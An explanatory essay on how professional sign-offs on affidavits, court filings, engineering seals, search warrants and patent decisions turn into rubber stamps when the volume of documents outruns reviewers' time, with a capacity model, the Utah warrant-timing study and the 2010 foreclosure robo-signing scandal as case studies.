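# Robo-signing and rubber-stamp approval when output outgrows human review

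## What a professional signature certifies

Many documents have no legal force until a particular person signs them. A federal court will strike a motion if no lawyer signs it. Building officials expect an engineer's seal on structural drawings, and Medicare pays for home nursing after a clinician certifies that the patient needs it. A lender that wants to foreclose through the courts usually files an affidavit, a written statement sworn to be true by one of its employees. A sign-off is an approval that a named person must give before a document takes effect. The person who gives it is the accountable signer, because a court, a licensing board or a prosecutor can take action against that person if the approval is false or negligent.

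The people who rely on these documents mostly cannot check them. The Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* (2010) explains that judges who receive affidavits cannot examine a mortgage company's books, and that errors seldom show in the affidavits themselves. A judge handling an emergency request may not even have heard from the other side. This happened in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), where a publisher sought an urgent order against a competitor based on five signed statements filed under seal. The justices thought the trial judge might sensibly have given the claims a little more weight because the company risked a penalty if they proved baseless.

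*The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025) traces the lawyer's signature to the English equity courts of Sir Thomas More's time, when it showed only that a litigant had consulted a lawyer and that the paper was in proper form. On this account, the idea that the lawyer also vouches for the merits of the claim emerged some three centuries later, in the 1800s, apparently with Justice Joseph Story.

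### Two jobs, and how they come apart

A modern sign-off rule gets somebody to check a document before it takes effect, and settles in advance who will be held responsible if the document is wrong.

In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered who should be punished for a baseless court filing. The lawyer Ray LeFlore had signed court papers alleging that somebody forged his client's signature on documents about a film script. The trial judge found that the allegation had no basis in fact and that counsel had not investigated it properly. He imposed a $100,000 penalty on LeFlore's law firm and later moved half of it to LeFlore. The Supreme Court held that the judge could punish only LeFlore. Justice Scalia reasoned that a lawyer's signature certifies both that the paper is sound and that the lawyer "personally has applied his own judgment"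 to it. Because the lawyer cannot delegate that judgment to a partner or trusted junior, Scalia concluded, he should bear the penalty himself.

Justice Marshall, alone in dissent, thought that a firm with its own money at risk would watch its lawyers more closely. He also noted that a signature identifies one person to answer the court's questions about a paper, which the court may need months or years after the filing. The rule has since changed to let a judge sanction the firm too. Marshall disagreed with the majority about which threat would produce the most care, but he did not dispute that the signer owed that care personally.

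A lawyer can be held responsible for a signed paper without having checked it. A lawyer from another state who wants to appear in a federal court must often bring in local counsel, a lawyer who belongs to that court's bar and signs the papers too. Richmond quotes a Georgia federal court as saying that it wants the local signature because it puts a member of the court's own bar "on the hook". In the leading case on the subject, *Val-Land Farms v. Third National Bank*, potato growers sued a bank on a theory that the trial judge called ludicrous, and he sanctioned their lead lawyer from Chicago and two local lawyers from Knoxville. The lawyers objected that he had held no hearing on what the Knoxville pair had actually done. The appeals court answered that it made no difference, and that if the two had signed purely on the Chicago lawyer's word, "so much the worse for them".

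In the Knoxville case, the signatures let the court sanction three people without needing to know whether two of them had ever examined the claim. But they hadn't prevented a hopeless lawsuit from being filed. A sign-off given without the review it states or implies is a nominal approval. The case shows why institutions can tolerate nominal approvals for a long time, since the signer remains liable even if they never did the review.

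### What four signers certify

How much review a signature implies depends on who is signing.

A person who signs an affidavit has the strictest duty to know the facts first-hand. Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires affidavits for or against a request for judgment without trial to be based on "personal knowledge", and state foreclosure affidavits often carry similar wording. The court in *Jameson v. Jameson* refused to accept a statement of what the signer "verily believes", because belief, "no matter how sincere, is not equivalent to knowledge". An affidavit usually also bears a notary's stamp, but the Congressional Research Service explains that the notary generally vouches only for the signer's identity and for her having signed when she said she did. The signer is responsible for everything else in the document and can face a perjury charge over it.

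An engineer's seal certifies that the engineer had direct control and personal supervision of the work, a standard the profession calls responsible charge. Hawaii's rules call it "supervision", and the Hawaii Board of Professional Engineers, Architects, Surveyors, and Landscape Architects' *Notice Regarding "Plan Stamping" & Consumer Resources* (2025) sets out two ways to meet it when somebody else has prepared the documents. The engineer can oversee the work, on site or remotely, with "direct control and detailed professional knowledge" of it, or can substantially redraw, redesign or recalculate the plans. Sealing documents that the engineer neither prepared nor supervised is plan stamping, which the board treats as misconduct. The engineer can lose the license and be fined $500 to $1,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate offense. On a literal reading, an engineer who only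 reviews someone else's finished drawings before sealing them, however carefully, is still plan stamping.

Physicians sign for different things on different forms. A physician who certifies medical necessity is making a clinical judgment that this patient needs this service, and an insurer pays based on that judgment. A co-signature on a record or order that somebody else wrote may certify quite little, depending on the rule behind it. Medicare's rule on *Nurse practitioners' services* in the Code of Federal Regulations covers a nurse practitioner's work only if he or she collaborates with a physician, but that physician need not be present or make "an independent evaluation of each patient". The same section lets a nurse practitioner "review and verify (sign and date)" notes written by residents, students or other members of the team instead of writing them out again, but he or she must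 still have performed the billed service in person.

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a paper filed in a US federal court certifies that it serves no improper purpose, that its legal arguments are not frivolous and that its factual claims have evidence behind them, all to the best of the lawyer's "knowledge, information, and belief", formed after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer may therefore sign on belief, which the maker of an affidavit may not do, but only after that inquiry. An earlier version of the rule also had the signer certify that he or she "has read" the paper. The current text omits those words, though a lawyer would struggle to call an inquiry reasonable if it left out reading the document. An honest mistake does not excuse a signer who skipped the inquiry, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Business Guides*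 that the test is what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the signer sincerely thought.

### How a sign-off becomes nominal

The crudest form of rubber-stamping is signing a document without opening it. Richmond recounts a California patent case, *Cedar Lane Technologies v. Blackmagic Design*, in which local counsel Kirk Anderson signed and filed a brief that his co-counsel had written. Anderson later told the judge that he had known at the time that the brief's reading of a procedural rule was frivolous, but hadn't known that the brief relied on it because he hadn't looked at the brief. Reading it, as his signature implied he had, would have caught the problem. The judge called him reckless and fined him $500. The medical counterpart is ghost reading, in which a radiologist signs a report on images they did not view.

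Other signers do check, but too briefly to find what is wrong. The publisher in *Business Guides* planted small errors, which it called seeds, in its trade directories to catch copiers, and it accused a one-man company of copying ten of them. When the judge's law clerk asked what was false in each listing, the publisher's research director spent a few minutes on the question and the publisher withdrew three. The director struck out a fourth before signing a sworn statement about the rest. The clerk had spent an hour telephoning the businesses and had found that nine of the ten listings contained no error. The trial judge dismissed the case and ordered the publisher to pay $13,865.66. The case shows unusually clearly how much checking was needed, because an hour of phone calls exposed the problem and the people who signed had not made them.

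A signer can also check a part, or a summary, and certify the whole. Beth Cottrell, an operations supervisor at Chase Home Finance, said under oath that her staff filled in the figures on foreclosure affidavits. According to the Congressional Research Service, she looked up a file herself when the staff raised a question about it and spent less time on the files that they passed. That is a sensible way to run an office. But every affidavit was a separate sworn statement about one household's debt, and a homeowner whose file raised no query received the same oath with less behind it. (Testimony like hers helped to make the word "robo-signing" famous in 2010.)

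Finally, the signer can let somebody else use the signature, which electronic filing has made easy. As late as 2001, the Supreme Court read "signed" in Rule 11 to mean a name written by hand, unless a court's local rules allowed otherwise. Under a 2018 amendment, a filing counts as signed if it is made through a lawyer's electronic account with the lawyer's authorization and has the lawyer's name in the signature block. In *Williams v. The Estates LLC*, another case Richmond collects, a North Carolina lawyer named John Matheny had given his Utah co-counsel "carte blanche" to add his name and signature to filings. A baseless motion for attorney's fees was filed under his name while he was on vacation, and he first saw it afterwards. The court could not have considered the motion without his signature, because the Utah lawyer did not belong to its bar. It fined Matheny $2,500 and published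 the order so that other lawyers would hear of it.

A document can be accurate even when its approval is nominal. If the figures in an unread affidavit happen to be right, then of Scalia's two claims, the one about the debt is true and only the one about the signer is false. Mortgage companies used this distinction in 2010 when they described their troubles as matters of process, not substance, and the Congressional Research Service agreed that a defective signature does not by itself make the underlying facts untrue. The argument is fair for any one file but much weaker as a defense of the practice, because nobody who later relies on the affidavits can tell which unread ones are accurate, and checking that was the signer's job.

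### Honest delegation

Signers can still rely on other people, as engineers do on staff who draw and lawyers do on associates who draft. Richmond cites several courts that let a lawyer rely to some extent on a colleague's investigation. In one case, a Minnesota court found local counsel's inquiry reasonable after lead counsel had assured him that a filing was proper, since only a careful reading of an unfamiliar state court order would have exposed the problem. But a New York federal judge said in 1985 that a lawyer must at least read the papers and have a good-faith basis for believing that they appear valid on their face.

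Delegation becomes false certification when signers claim to have done something they did not do. A notary who stamps an affidavit after watching a stranger sign it has certified honestly even if everything in it is false, because she never vouched for its contents. Her certificate is false if she did not see the signing, even when the affidavit is accurate. Likewise, a Medicare signer who verifies a student's note is honest only if he or she has gone over the note rather than clicked past it.

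A signer whose review falls short of what the signature certifies can either review more or certify less. Some rules allow the signer to certify less. Under Rule 11, a lawyer can state that a factual claim will probably have support after further investigation, rather than certify that it has support now. A lawyer who signs for an absent colleague can write the colleague's name, then "by" and her own initials, which tells the court who signed, though both lawyers remain responsible. The maker of an affidavit has much less room to certify less, because a court that requires knowledge will not accept a statement of belief. An engineer who did not supervise the work must redo a good part of it or leave the seal off.

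A company can produce ten times as many affidavits, drawings, chart notes or briefs by hiring more typists and contractors or buying better software. Signing can easily keep pace, since it takes only a pen stroke or a login and can happen even while the signer is on vacation. But reading the documents takes the signer's own working time, so when output grows, a sign-off rule may produce more signatures without more review.

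## How review capacity runs out as volume grows

Reviewers have a fixed number of hours, and every document takes some of them. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on the review of AI-written submissions, writes the limit as an inequality:

$$V \times L \le C$$

The review load is VL, where V is the number of items that arrive for sign-off in a period and L is the reviewer time each item needs at the depth the institution requires. The review capacity, C, is the reviewer time available in the same period. The coverage ratio is capacity divided by load, or C/(VL). Reviewers have time to read everything properly if this ratio is at least one; otherwise they have to skip or skim some items.

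L is the time an item needs, which may differ from the time a reviewer spends on it. An office that cuts its reading from fifteen minutes to five has lowered L only if reviewers now catch in five minutes what they used to catch in fifteen. Otherwise the load is unchanged, and the office is leaving more of the necessary review undone.

### An office of ten reviewers

Suppose an office employs ten reviewers, each with 150 hours a month for reading, and each item takes 15 minutes. That gives the office 1,500 hours a month, enough for 6,000 items. If exactly 6,000 arrive, the coverage ratio is one. Now suppose the people who write the documents get better software, and volume doubles or grows tenfold while the number of reviewers stays the same.

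| Items a month | Reviewer hours needed | Coverage ratio | Reviewers needed for full review | Backlog after a year if ten reviewers read everything properly | Time per item if ten reviewers look at everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1,500 | 1.0 | 10 | none | 15 minutes |
| 12,000 | 3,000 | 0.5 | 20 | 72,000 | 7.5 minutes |
| 60,000 | 15,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 648,000 | 90 seconds |

The office can respond in five ways, alone or in combination.

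It can keep reading each item for the full 15 minutes and let a queue form. An item that arrives at the end of the first year then waits one year if volume has doubled, or nine years if volume has grown tenfold.

It can hire. Doubled volume takes ten more reviewers, and tenfold volume takes ninety, all of whom the office must find, train and pay.

It can read a random sample of 6,000 items a month at full depth and let the others through without individual approval. A random sample gives a good estimate of how many errors the whole batch contains, but it doesn't help a person whose document fell outside the sample. Sampling also isn't allowed under a law that requires a named person to approve every document.

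It can cut the time per item, to seven and a half minutes or to 90 seconds.

Or it can have its reviewers read what they have time for and sign the rest unread.

An outsider can detect a queue, because applicants know when they filed. New reviewers appear in the budget. An office that samples openly issues documents that carry no individual approval, and anyone can see that the approval is missing. But an office that skims, or signs unread, sends out every document on time, from the same staff, with the same signature on each. (An office that samples and then signs everything belongs here too, since it has signed the unsampled items unread.)

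The office's own figures may not reveal the problem either. Suppose 2% of items contain a serious error and a proper reading catches 80% of those. At 6,000 items a month, all of them read, reviewers catch 96 of the 120 bad items and miss 24. At 60,000 items, with 6,000 read and 54,000 signed unread, reviewers still catch 96, but 1,104 of the 1,200 bad items get through. A manager who tracks rejections sees 96 a month in both cases. In Naito's notation, if each of V items contains an error with probability p and review catches an error with probability d, the institution observes Vpd errors and gets no feedback from the Vp(1 − d) it misses.

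### Compound growth against steady hiring

The example treats the rise in volume as a single jump. Naito asks what happens when the load keeps growing by a fixed percentage each year while the office adds a fixed number of reviewers. Let g be the annual growth rate of the load, let a be the yearly addition to capacity as a fraction of its starting level, and let s be the initial slack, which is capacity divided by load at the start. If s is greater than one, the office begins with time to spare. Load catches up with capacity at the time t* when

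$$(1+g)^{t^*} = s\,(1 + a t^*)$$

Taking logarithms gives Naito's formula:

$$t^* = \frac{\ln s + \ln(1 + a t^*)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

For any g above zero, t* is finite. The load grows by more each year, while hiring adds the same amount of capacity each year, so steady hiring can delay the crossing but can't prevent it.

The formula also shows that extra capacity does little to delay the crossing. Slack and hiring enter only through logarithms, whereas the growth rate is in the denominator. If capacity is otherwise flat, doubling it postpones the crossing by ln 2/ln(1 + g), or 2.6 years at 30% annual growth. At that rate, a permanent 95% cut in load postpones it by 11.4 years. Lowering the growth rate from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the remaining time, which is why Naito would rather limit the inflow than keep adding reviewers.

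If the ten-reviewer office starts with 3,000 items a month, half of what it can handle, and volume grows by 30% a year, it runs out of capacity after about 2.6 years without hiring. Hiring one reviewer a year extends that to 3.9 years, and hiring two a year extends it to about five and a half. Hiring five a year, half the original staff, extends it to a little over nine years.

These figures follow from the assumptions, and Naito fitted none of them to data. He calls the inequality an "uncalibrated hypothesis" about institutional capacity. The "finite time" can also be long. At 3% annual growth, an office with twice the capacity it needs has 23 years before it runs out.

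The result depends heavily on the assumption of linear hiring. Naito shows that if review capacity grows at a compound rate at least as fast as the load, the load never overtakes it. A business that earns a fee on every document could achieve this by spending a fixed share of each fee on review, so that capacity grows in step with volume. Whether it does so depends on cost and on whether enough trained reviewers exist.

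Naito also restricts the argument to institutions where anyone may submit, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, because they don't control V. This excludes a hospital whose fixed medical staff use AI to help with diagnosis, since the hospital controls the caseload that determines the volume. He cites some signs of rapid growth at the open institutions. Across more than two million preprints, researchers who adopted large language models raised their output by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on their field and background. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. One month's surge doesn't establish a growth rate, but a lasting jump of that size would use up as much slack as almost four years of growth at 30% a year.

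### Whether each item can take less time

The result holds only if the load, which is volume times time per item, grows. If volume rises by 30% a year, time per item has to fall by 23% a year to keep the load flat. A review that takes 15 minutes today would have to take about four minutes in five years and 65 seconds in ten. Better tools might achieve the first few years of that reduction. For example, a program that finds the one changed paragraph in a long form saves the reviewer substantial work.

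Naito gives reasons to doubt that L will fall so far. He divides a reviewer's work on an AI-written text into identifying what kind of statement a passage makes (such as a measured fact or an inference), judging whether it is sound, and acting on the judgment, for instance by drafting a reasoned rejection. More accurate software may shorten the judging, though he suspects that much of the saving comes from reviewers checking less because errors have become rare. He argues that the other two tasks don't shrink as accuracy improves. His argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement, so the claim that L won't fall quickly remains open. He treats the growth of L as uncertain and includes a case in which it stays constant.

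An institution can also simply declare that L has fallen and shorten the time it allows. Checking that claim requires looking at the decisions, because reviewers who really need less time should reach the same decisions in fewer hours.

### Patent examiners with half the time

The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office gives examiners less time per application each time it promotes them, on the theory that senior examiners work faster. An examiner reads an application, searches earlier patents and publications, and decides whether the invention is new and more than an obvious step from what already exists. Frakes and Wasserman report that this takes 19 hours on average. Each promotion up the federal pay scale cuts the hours allowed by 10 to 15%. For an application in artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 to 23.4 at GS-14. For compound tools, one of the simplest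 fields, it falls from 19.7 to 10.2.

The law presumes that a patent application qualifies, so an examiner who can't state a reason for rejection must grant the patent. An examiner who runs out of time to look for a reason is therefore more likely to grant it.

Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onward that reached a final outcome by July 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after a promotion, so that a naturally generous examiner couldn't distort the result. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a group of eight to fifteen examiners in the same field, which makes it less likely that promoted examiners received easier cases.

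Grant rates rose as examiners moved up the pay scale. At GS-14, where they had about half as much time per application as at GS-7, examiners granted 9 to 19 percentage points more of their applications than they had at GS-7, depending on the statistical controls. The overall grant rate in the period was 68%. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would issue about 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner.

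The share of rejections based on obviousness also fell, by 4.4 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14. These rejections take longer than any other kind because the examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents. In issued patents, the share of cited earlier work found by the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 4 points.

The extra patents seem to have been worth less. Owners must pay to keep a patent in force, and they were 21 percentage points less likely to renew patents from GS-14 examiners after four years, and 42 points less likely after eight. Citations by later patents are weaker evidence, since they rose slightly up to GS-11 and then fell back to roughly where they had started. None of these measures shows that a patent was legally invalid, as Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge. Something else about the patents must also have changed, because the extra patents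 can't explain the whole eight-year drop. By the study's numbers, they make up little more than a quarter of what top-grade examiners issue, so the average couldn't have dropped by 42 points even if owners had let every one of them lapse.

Examiners are promoted on different schedules, which let Frakes and Wasserman separate the effect of grade from that of years of service. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and tended to drift down afterwards. Examiners who had spent nine years or more at GS-14 had grant rates about 7 percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. This pattern counts against the explanation that examiners grow lax with age. It also counts against higher pay as the cause, since salaries keep rising within a grade.

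Lighter supervision is harder to rule out. Examiners gain the power to sign some decisions alone partway through GS-13, and all of them at GS-14. In the estimate that controls for years of service, grant rates eventually rise by 11 points, 5 of them before either change. Formal signing power can't account for those first 5 points, though it may account for some of the rest. Supervisors may also informally relax their review as an examiner is promoted. Frakes and Wasserman reply that obviousness rejections fell most and rejections for unpatentable subject matter didn't fall at all, which looks more like a shortage of time than shirking. This pattern is only weak evidence against shirking, because a shirking examiner might well drop the most laborious work first.

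A smaller doubt is whether applications were assigned fully at random in the lower grades, since the share from large companies rose by about 4.5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-12 before leveling off.

Less time per application remains the best single explanation, because the time allowed falls at every promotion and the cut fits the kind of work that examiners dropped. The 19-point estimate probably includes some of the other influences. Estimates with tighter controls are mostly between 9 and 14 points, which is still a large effect. The patent itself doesn't show that the examiner had less time. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) reached the same conclusions in the version published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*.

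The schedule cut senior examiners' hours by more than their speed improved. They may well be faster, and the decline in grant rates within each grade suggests that they partly learn to cope with the shorter allowance. With a fixed budget, restoring the lost hours would mean processing fewer applications and lengthen the queue. Frakes and Wasserman suggest smaller or more gradual cuts, and higher fees if the office needs money to pay for the extra time.

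### Three minutes for a search warrant

Patent examiners have an official allowance of hours. For most signers, nobody records how long they spend reading, so skimming is hard to prove. Utah's courts are an exception. Police generally need a warrant from a judge before they search a home or obtain someone's phone records. The judge reads an officer's sworn statement and decides whether it gives good enough reason to expect evidence of a crime. Utah's electronic system logs, to the second, when the judge opens the statement and when the judge decides.

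De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, used those logs to measure how long 119 judges took to review 33,465 warrant applications between March 2017 and January 2020. The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds. The median was 2 minutes and 50 seconds for approvals and 6 minutes and 54 seconds for denials, and a tenth of approvals took less than a minute. Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually. The times are upper limits, because the clock runs until the decision whether or not the judge is reading.

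The median approved statement was 979 words long, which would take an average adult, reading nonfiction at 238 words a minute, just over four minutes to read. Judges probably read legal text faster, and they can skip the standard wording and the officer's account of his or her qualifications. The facts alone had a median length of 465 words, or about two minutes at the average pace. A typical review therefore left time to read the facts but little time to think about them. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed, or didn't finish, at least half of the statements they approved. Before controlling for other factors, they found almost no correlation between the length of a statement and the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). After they controlled for those factors, about 600 extra words added a minute.

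Resubmitted warrants and warrants that share the same facts both occur, but they don't explain why the typical review is so short. Court officials had offered these explanations when The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported on very short reviews. They said a judge who has already turned down a warrant needs only a moment to check the correction, and officers in a large investigation may file several warrants based on the same facts. Counting only first submissions, de Figueiredo and colleagues found a median approval time of 3:05. Excluding statements that closely matched another one lowered the median slightly, to 2:39. Drunk-driving warrants, which are short, urgent and nearly identical, were approved faster, but without them the median was still only 3:11.

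Members of the Utah judiciary still dispute the study's conclusions, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). They have some grounds to do so, because the logs record time spent, while the coverage ratio depends on how much time a proper review requires. De Figueiredo and colleagues concede they have no baseline for that.

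The study also doesn't show that rising volume made the reviews short. Applications rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 42 a day in January 2020, but the average judge handled only 281 in nearly three years. Spending 15 minutes on each application would have taken a judge about 70 hours over the whole period, so warrants alone could hardly have used up the judges' time.

Average workloads may understate the pressure on reviewers. One Utah judge reviewed 4,015 warrants. Judges there review warrants during on-call shifts, when many also handle arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions, sometimes late at night. A heavy load of one kind of case can also weaken review of other kinds. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite work by the legal scholar Bert Huang on federal appeals courts that received a surge of immigration cases after September 11, 2001. His results suggest that those courts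 then found fewer problems in trial judges' rulings in unrelated civil cases.

Still, quick approvals are older than electronic warrants. De Figueiredo and colleagues describe a 1985 study that observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of 2 minutes and 12 seconds. In the most extreme cases, judges in the same Utah district differed ninefold or tenfold in their typical review time, which workload alone can't easily explain.

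## Foreclosure affidavits and debt suits signed in bulk

Jeffrey Stephan did not have enough working hours to read the foreclosure papers he signed for GMAC Mortgage, whereas Utah's judges had time to spend longer on each warrant. GMAC was a mortgage servicer, a company that collects payments for a loan's owner and forecloses when the borrower stops paying. Stephan led its "document execution team" in Fort Washington, Pennsylvania. In 2010 he estimated that outside lawyers sent the team about 400 new requests a day.

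On August 5, 2009, Stephan signed an affidavit in a case against Nicole Bradbury, a Maine homeowner. She had lost her job and couldn't afford her $474 monthly mortgage payment, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Her volunteer lawyer, Thomas Cox, who had once handled foreclosures for banks, questioned Stephan under oath the following June. Stephan didn't remember signing the affidavit, but he described his routine. The transcript, *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), covers most of how such an affidavit got from the lawyer who drafted it to the judge.

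### The route of one affidavit

In the 23 states where lenders mostly foreclose through the courts, the servicer usually asks for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. An affidavit takes the place of a witness. *Foreclosed Justice* (Cox, 2010), written testimony to Congress, explains that if the homeowner doesn't respond, the judge has no other evidence. Few homeowners respond. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, cites a court filing in which GMAC said homeowners had contested only about 4% of its more than 4,000 New Jersey foreclosures. Courts insisted that the signer know the facts personally because in most cases they would hear from nobody else.

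GMAC's outside lawyer wrote the affidavit, filled in the figures for the debt and left the signer's name blank. The lawyer then uploaded it to a signature queue on a shared computer system. One member of Stephan's team printed it, and another stamped Stephan's name and the title "limited signing officer" into the blanks. Nobody on the team checked the facts. Team members then brought folders of these papers to Stephan's cubicle.

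Stephan said that he opened GMAC's loan database and compared the principal, interest, late charges and escrow (money held for taxes and insurance) with the figures on the page, "in general terms" rather than to the penny. He also looked at the borrower's name, any due date, and whether he had authority to sign for the company named. He didn't read the other paragraphs, including one in which he swore that a true copy of Bradbury's promissory note, her written promise to repay, was attached. He didn't inspect attachments or even check that they were there.

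Stephan handed the signed papers back to his staff, who took them to one of about six notaries in the department. The notaries certified that he had appeared before them, though he had not. In a deposition for an earlier Florida case (*Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan*, 2009), he had agreed that a notary would commonly stamp a document the day after he signed it.

Staff then sent the affidavit back to the lawyer by courier, and the lawyer filed it. The Maine court at first ruled against Bradbury, but after Stephan's testimony it set that judgment aside, ordered a trial and made GMAC pay some of the legal fees, according to *Retired Maine Attorney Attracts Spotlight For Work In GMAC Robo-Signer Case* (2010).

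Stephan testified that he relied on the lawyers to make sure the documents were correct, while the lawyers relied on his oath when they filed them. His one check could catch a mistyped figure but not an error in GMAC's database. He didn't know how payments got into the database or how the company kept it accurate. Nobody at a servicer with 2.4 million loans can remember one borrower's payments, so any witness has to rely on records. Cox argues that the witness should at least be able to vouch for those records, as he or she would have to at a trial. Stephan's training had lasted three days, with no written materials, and GMAC had taught him nothing about summary judgment, though he knew that judges relied on the affidavits.

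### Seconds per document

In December 2009 Stephan gave a "round number" of 10,000 documents signed a month. In June 2010 he said the number had recently decreased to between 6,000 and 8,000, and that the earlier figure might have been right at the time. Over four 40-hour weeks, 10,000 documents a month leaves about 58 seconds for each, and 6,000 leaves 96 seconds.

Some press reports gave a figure of 1.5 minutes per document. At that rate, signing 10,000 documents a month would take 250 hours, or roughly eight hours every day, including weekends. A 160-hour month would allow for 6,400 documents, near the bottom of Stephan's range. These figures assume that he did nothing but sign, although he also supervised 14 people.

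He estimated that he spent five to ten minutes on each summary judgment affidavit. At five minutes each, reviewing 400 documents a day would take more than 33 hours. His estimate could still be true, because the folders also held deeds, mortgage assignments (documents that transfer a mortgage from one owner to another) and other papers. But at that pace, 160 hours would cover only 1,920 affidavits and leave no time for the thousands of other documents.

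Beth Cottrell of Chase Home Finance was under less pressure than Stephan but checked less. In the *Deposition of Beth Ann Cottrell* (2010), she said that she and seven other managers together signed about 18,000 documents a month. That averages 2,250 each, or more than four minutes per document in a 160-hour month. Her staff brought her the files they had questions about. In a Florida foreclosure against Judith Koren, she had sworn that she had examined Chase's books and records on the loan and had personal knowledge of their contents, but she testified that she had looked at none of the records. "I have personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge," she explained. Even if her staff had the figures right, the court had no sworn statement from any of them and could not question them through her.

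On the morning of her deposition in the Koren case, Cottrell looked at the promissory note for the first time and found two different versions in the file, one stamped "void". She had sworn that Chase could enforce the note without knowing that there were two. She guessed that the voided version contained a mistake. That may well be right, but a judge reading her affidavit would not have known to ask about it.

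Signers at other companies gave similar accounts. A Wells Fargo executive signed as many as 150 foreclosure documents a day and verified only the dates, according to The Real Deal's *Exec only checked dates on foreclosure docs* (2010). Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank said she spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each document, as ProPublica noted in a digest of the testimony. Paltrow (2011) reports in *Mortgage mess redux*, a Reuters investigation, that Bryan Bly testified he signed as many as 5,000 mortgage assignments a day for Nationwide Title Clearing, a Florida contractor that prepared mortgage papers for banks.

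| Signer | Output | Time per document if signing filled an eight-hour day or a 160-hour month | What the signer checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephan, GMAC | 6,000 to 10,000 a month | 58 to 96 seconds | Figures, borrower's name, authority to sign |
| Cottrell, Chase | about 2,250 a month (average of eight managers) | 4 minutes 16 seconds | Nothing, unless staff raised a question |
| Executive, Wells Fargo | up to 150 a day | 3 minutes 12 seconds | Dates |
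| Bly, Nationwide Title Clearing | up to 5,000 a day | 6 seconds | Nothing |

The time available to these signers varied more than fortyfold, but none of them routinely read the documents through. Stephan and Bly had too many documents to do so. Volume is a weaker explanation for Cottrell and the Wells Fargo executive, though other duties must have taken up some of their time.

Some signers didn't know enough to judge the documents, however much time they had. Peter Ticktin, a Florida lawyer defending 3,000 homeowners, gathered 150 depositions of bank employees. Some couldn't define "affidavit", and several said they knew they were lying when they signed, according to the Star-Advertiser's *‘Robo-signers’ were no experts*.

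### Forged signatures at DocX

Bly signed as a "vice president" of several banks that did not employ him. He also testified that Nationwide electronically stamped his signature on other assignments he never saw.

DocX, a company in Alpharetta, Georgia, belonged to Lender Processing Services, whose computer system GMAC used to exchange documents with its lawyers. Banks had authorized a DocX employee named Linda Green to sign for them, but other workers, many of them temporary, signed her name as well. Her name appeared in county land records in many handwritings and as an officer of many banks. Notaries then certified the signatures as genuine. Federal prosecutors counted more than one million documents fraudulently signed and notarized between 2003 and 2009.

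Stephan signed his own name, so Cox could at least find and question him. A forged "Linda Green" signature led to someone who had never handled the document. A sign-off is supposed to mean that someone has checked the document and can answer for it, and neither was true of the forgeries.

Lorraine Brown, who founded DocX, pleaded guilty in November 2012 to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud. A federal judge sentenced her to five years in prison the following year. Lender Processing Services paid $35 million under a non-prosecution agreement.

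### Exposure, freeze and settlement

A Florida judge had already found in 2006 that GMAC had "submitted false testimony" in a 2004 affidavit, and ordered the company to prove that it had changed its practices. GMAC's legal staff filed a company-wide policy directive that was supposed to correct them, but nobody from the court checked how GMAC signed its next affidavits. Cox reports that the company never followed the directive, and that Margie Kwiatanowski, the employee whose testimony had exposed the problem, later became Stephan's supervisor.

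Lawyers who compared cases later exposed the practice. Ice Legal, a small Florida firm, began questioning signers at several mortgage companies and posted the transcripts online, where other homeowners' lawyers could use them, according to the ABA Journal's *How a BigLaw Refugee Spurred a Foreclosure Uproar*. Cox was one of the lawyers who used them. When he shared his own transcript of Stephan's testimony, GMAC asked the Maine court to penalize him for "malicious dissemination" and to make him retrieve the copies. The court refused on September 24, 2010, and sanctioned GMAC for acting in bad faith.

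Four days earlier, GMAC had announced that it was suspending evictions in the 23 states where foreclosures go through the courts. The Congressional Research Service reports that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and PNC followed. Bank of America extended its freeze to all 50 states on October 8 and announced ten days later that it would resume foreclosures in the original 23 states. The attorneys general of all 50 states opened investigations. Ohio's attorney general sued GMAC, its parent company and one of its employees for fraud.

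In spring 2011, federal bank regulators settled with 14 servicers, which promised to stop filing false documents and to compensate some of the people they had harmed. The companies neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. Paltrow points out that many of the practices they gave up were already illegal and the regulators let the banks oversee their own internal investigations.

In February 2012, 49 states and the federal government reached the larger settlement, a $25 billion deal with the five biggest servicers, as the ABA Journal's *Opening Statements* recounts. The deal required affidavit signers to review reliable evidence that the borrower was in default and that the servicer had the right to foreclose. They had to sign by hand, except where a court allowed electronic filing, and servicers could not pay them by volume in ways that encouraged haste. An outside monitor tested whether the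 servicers complied.

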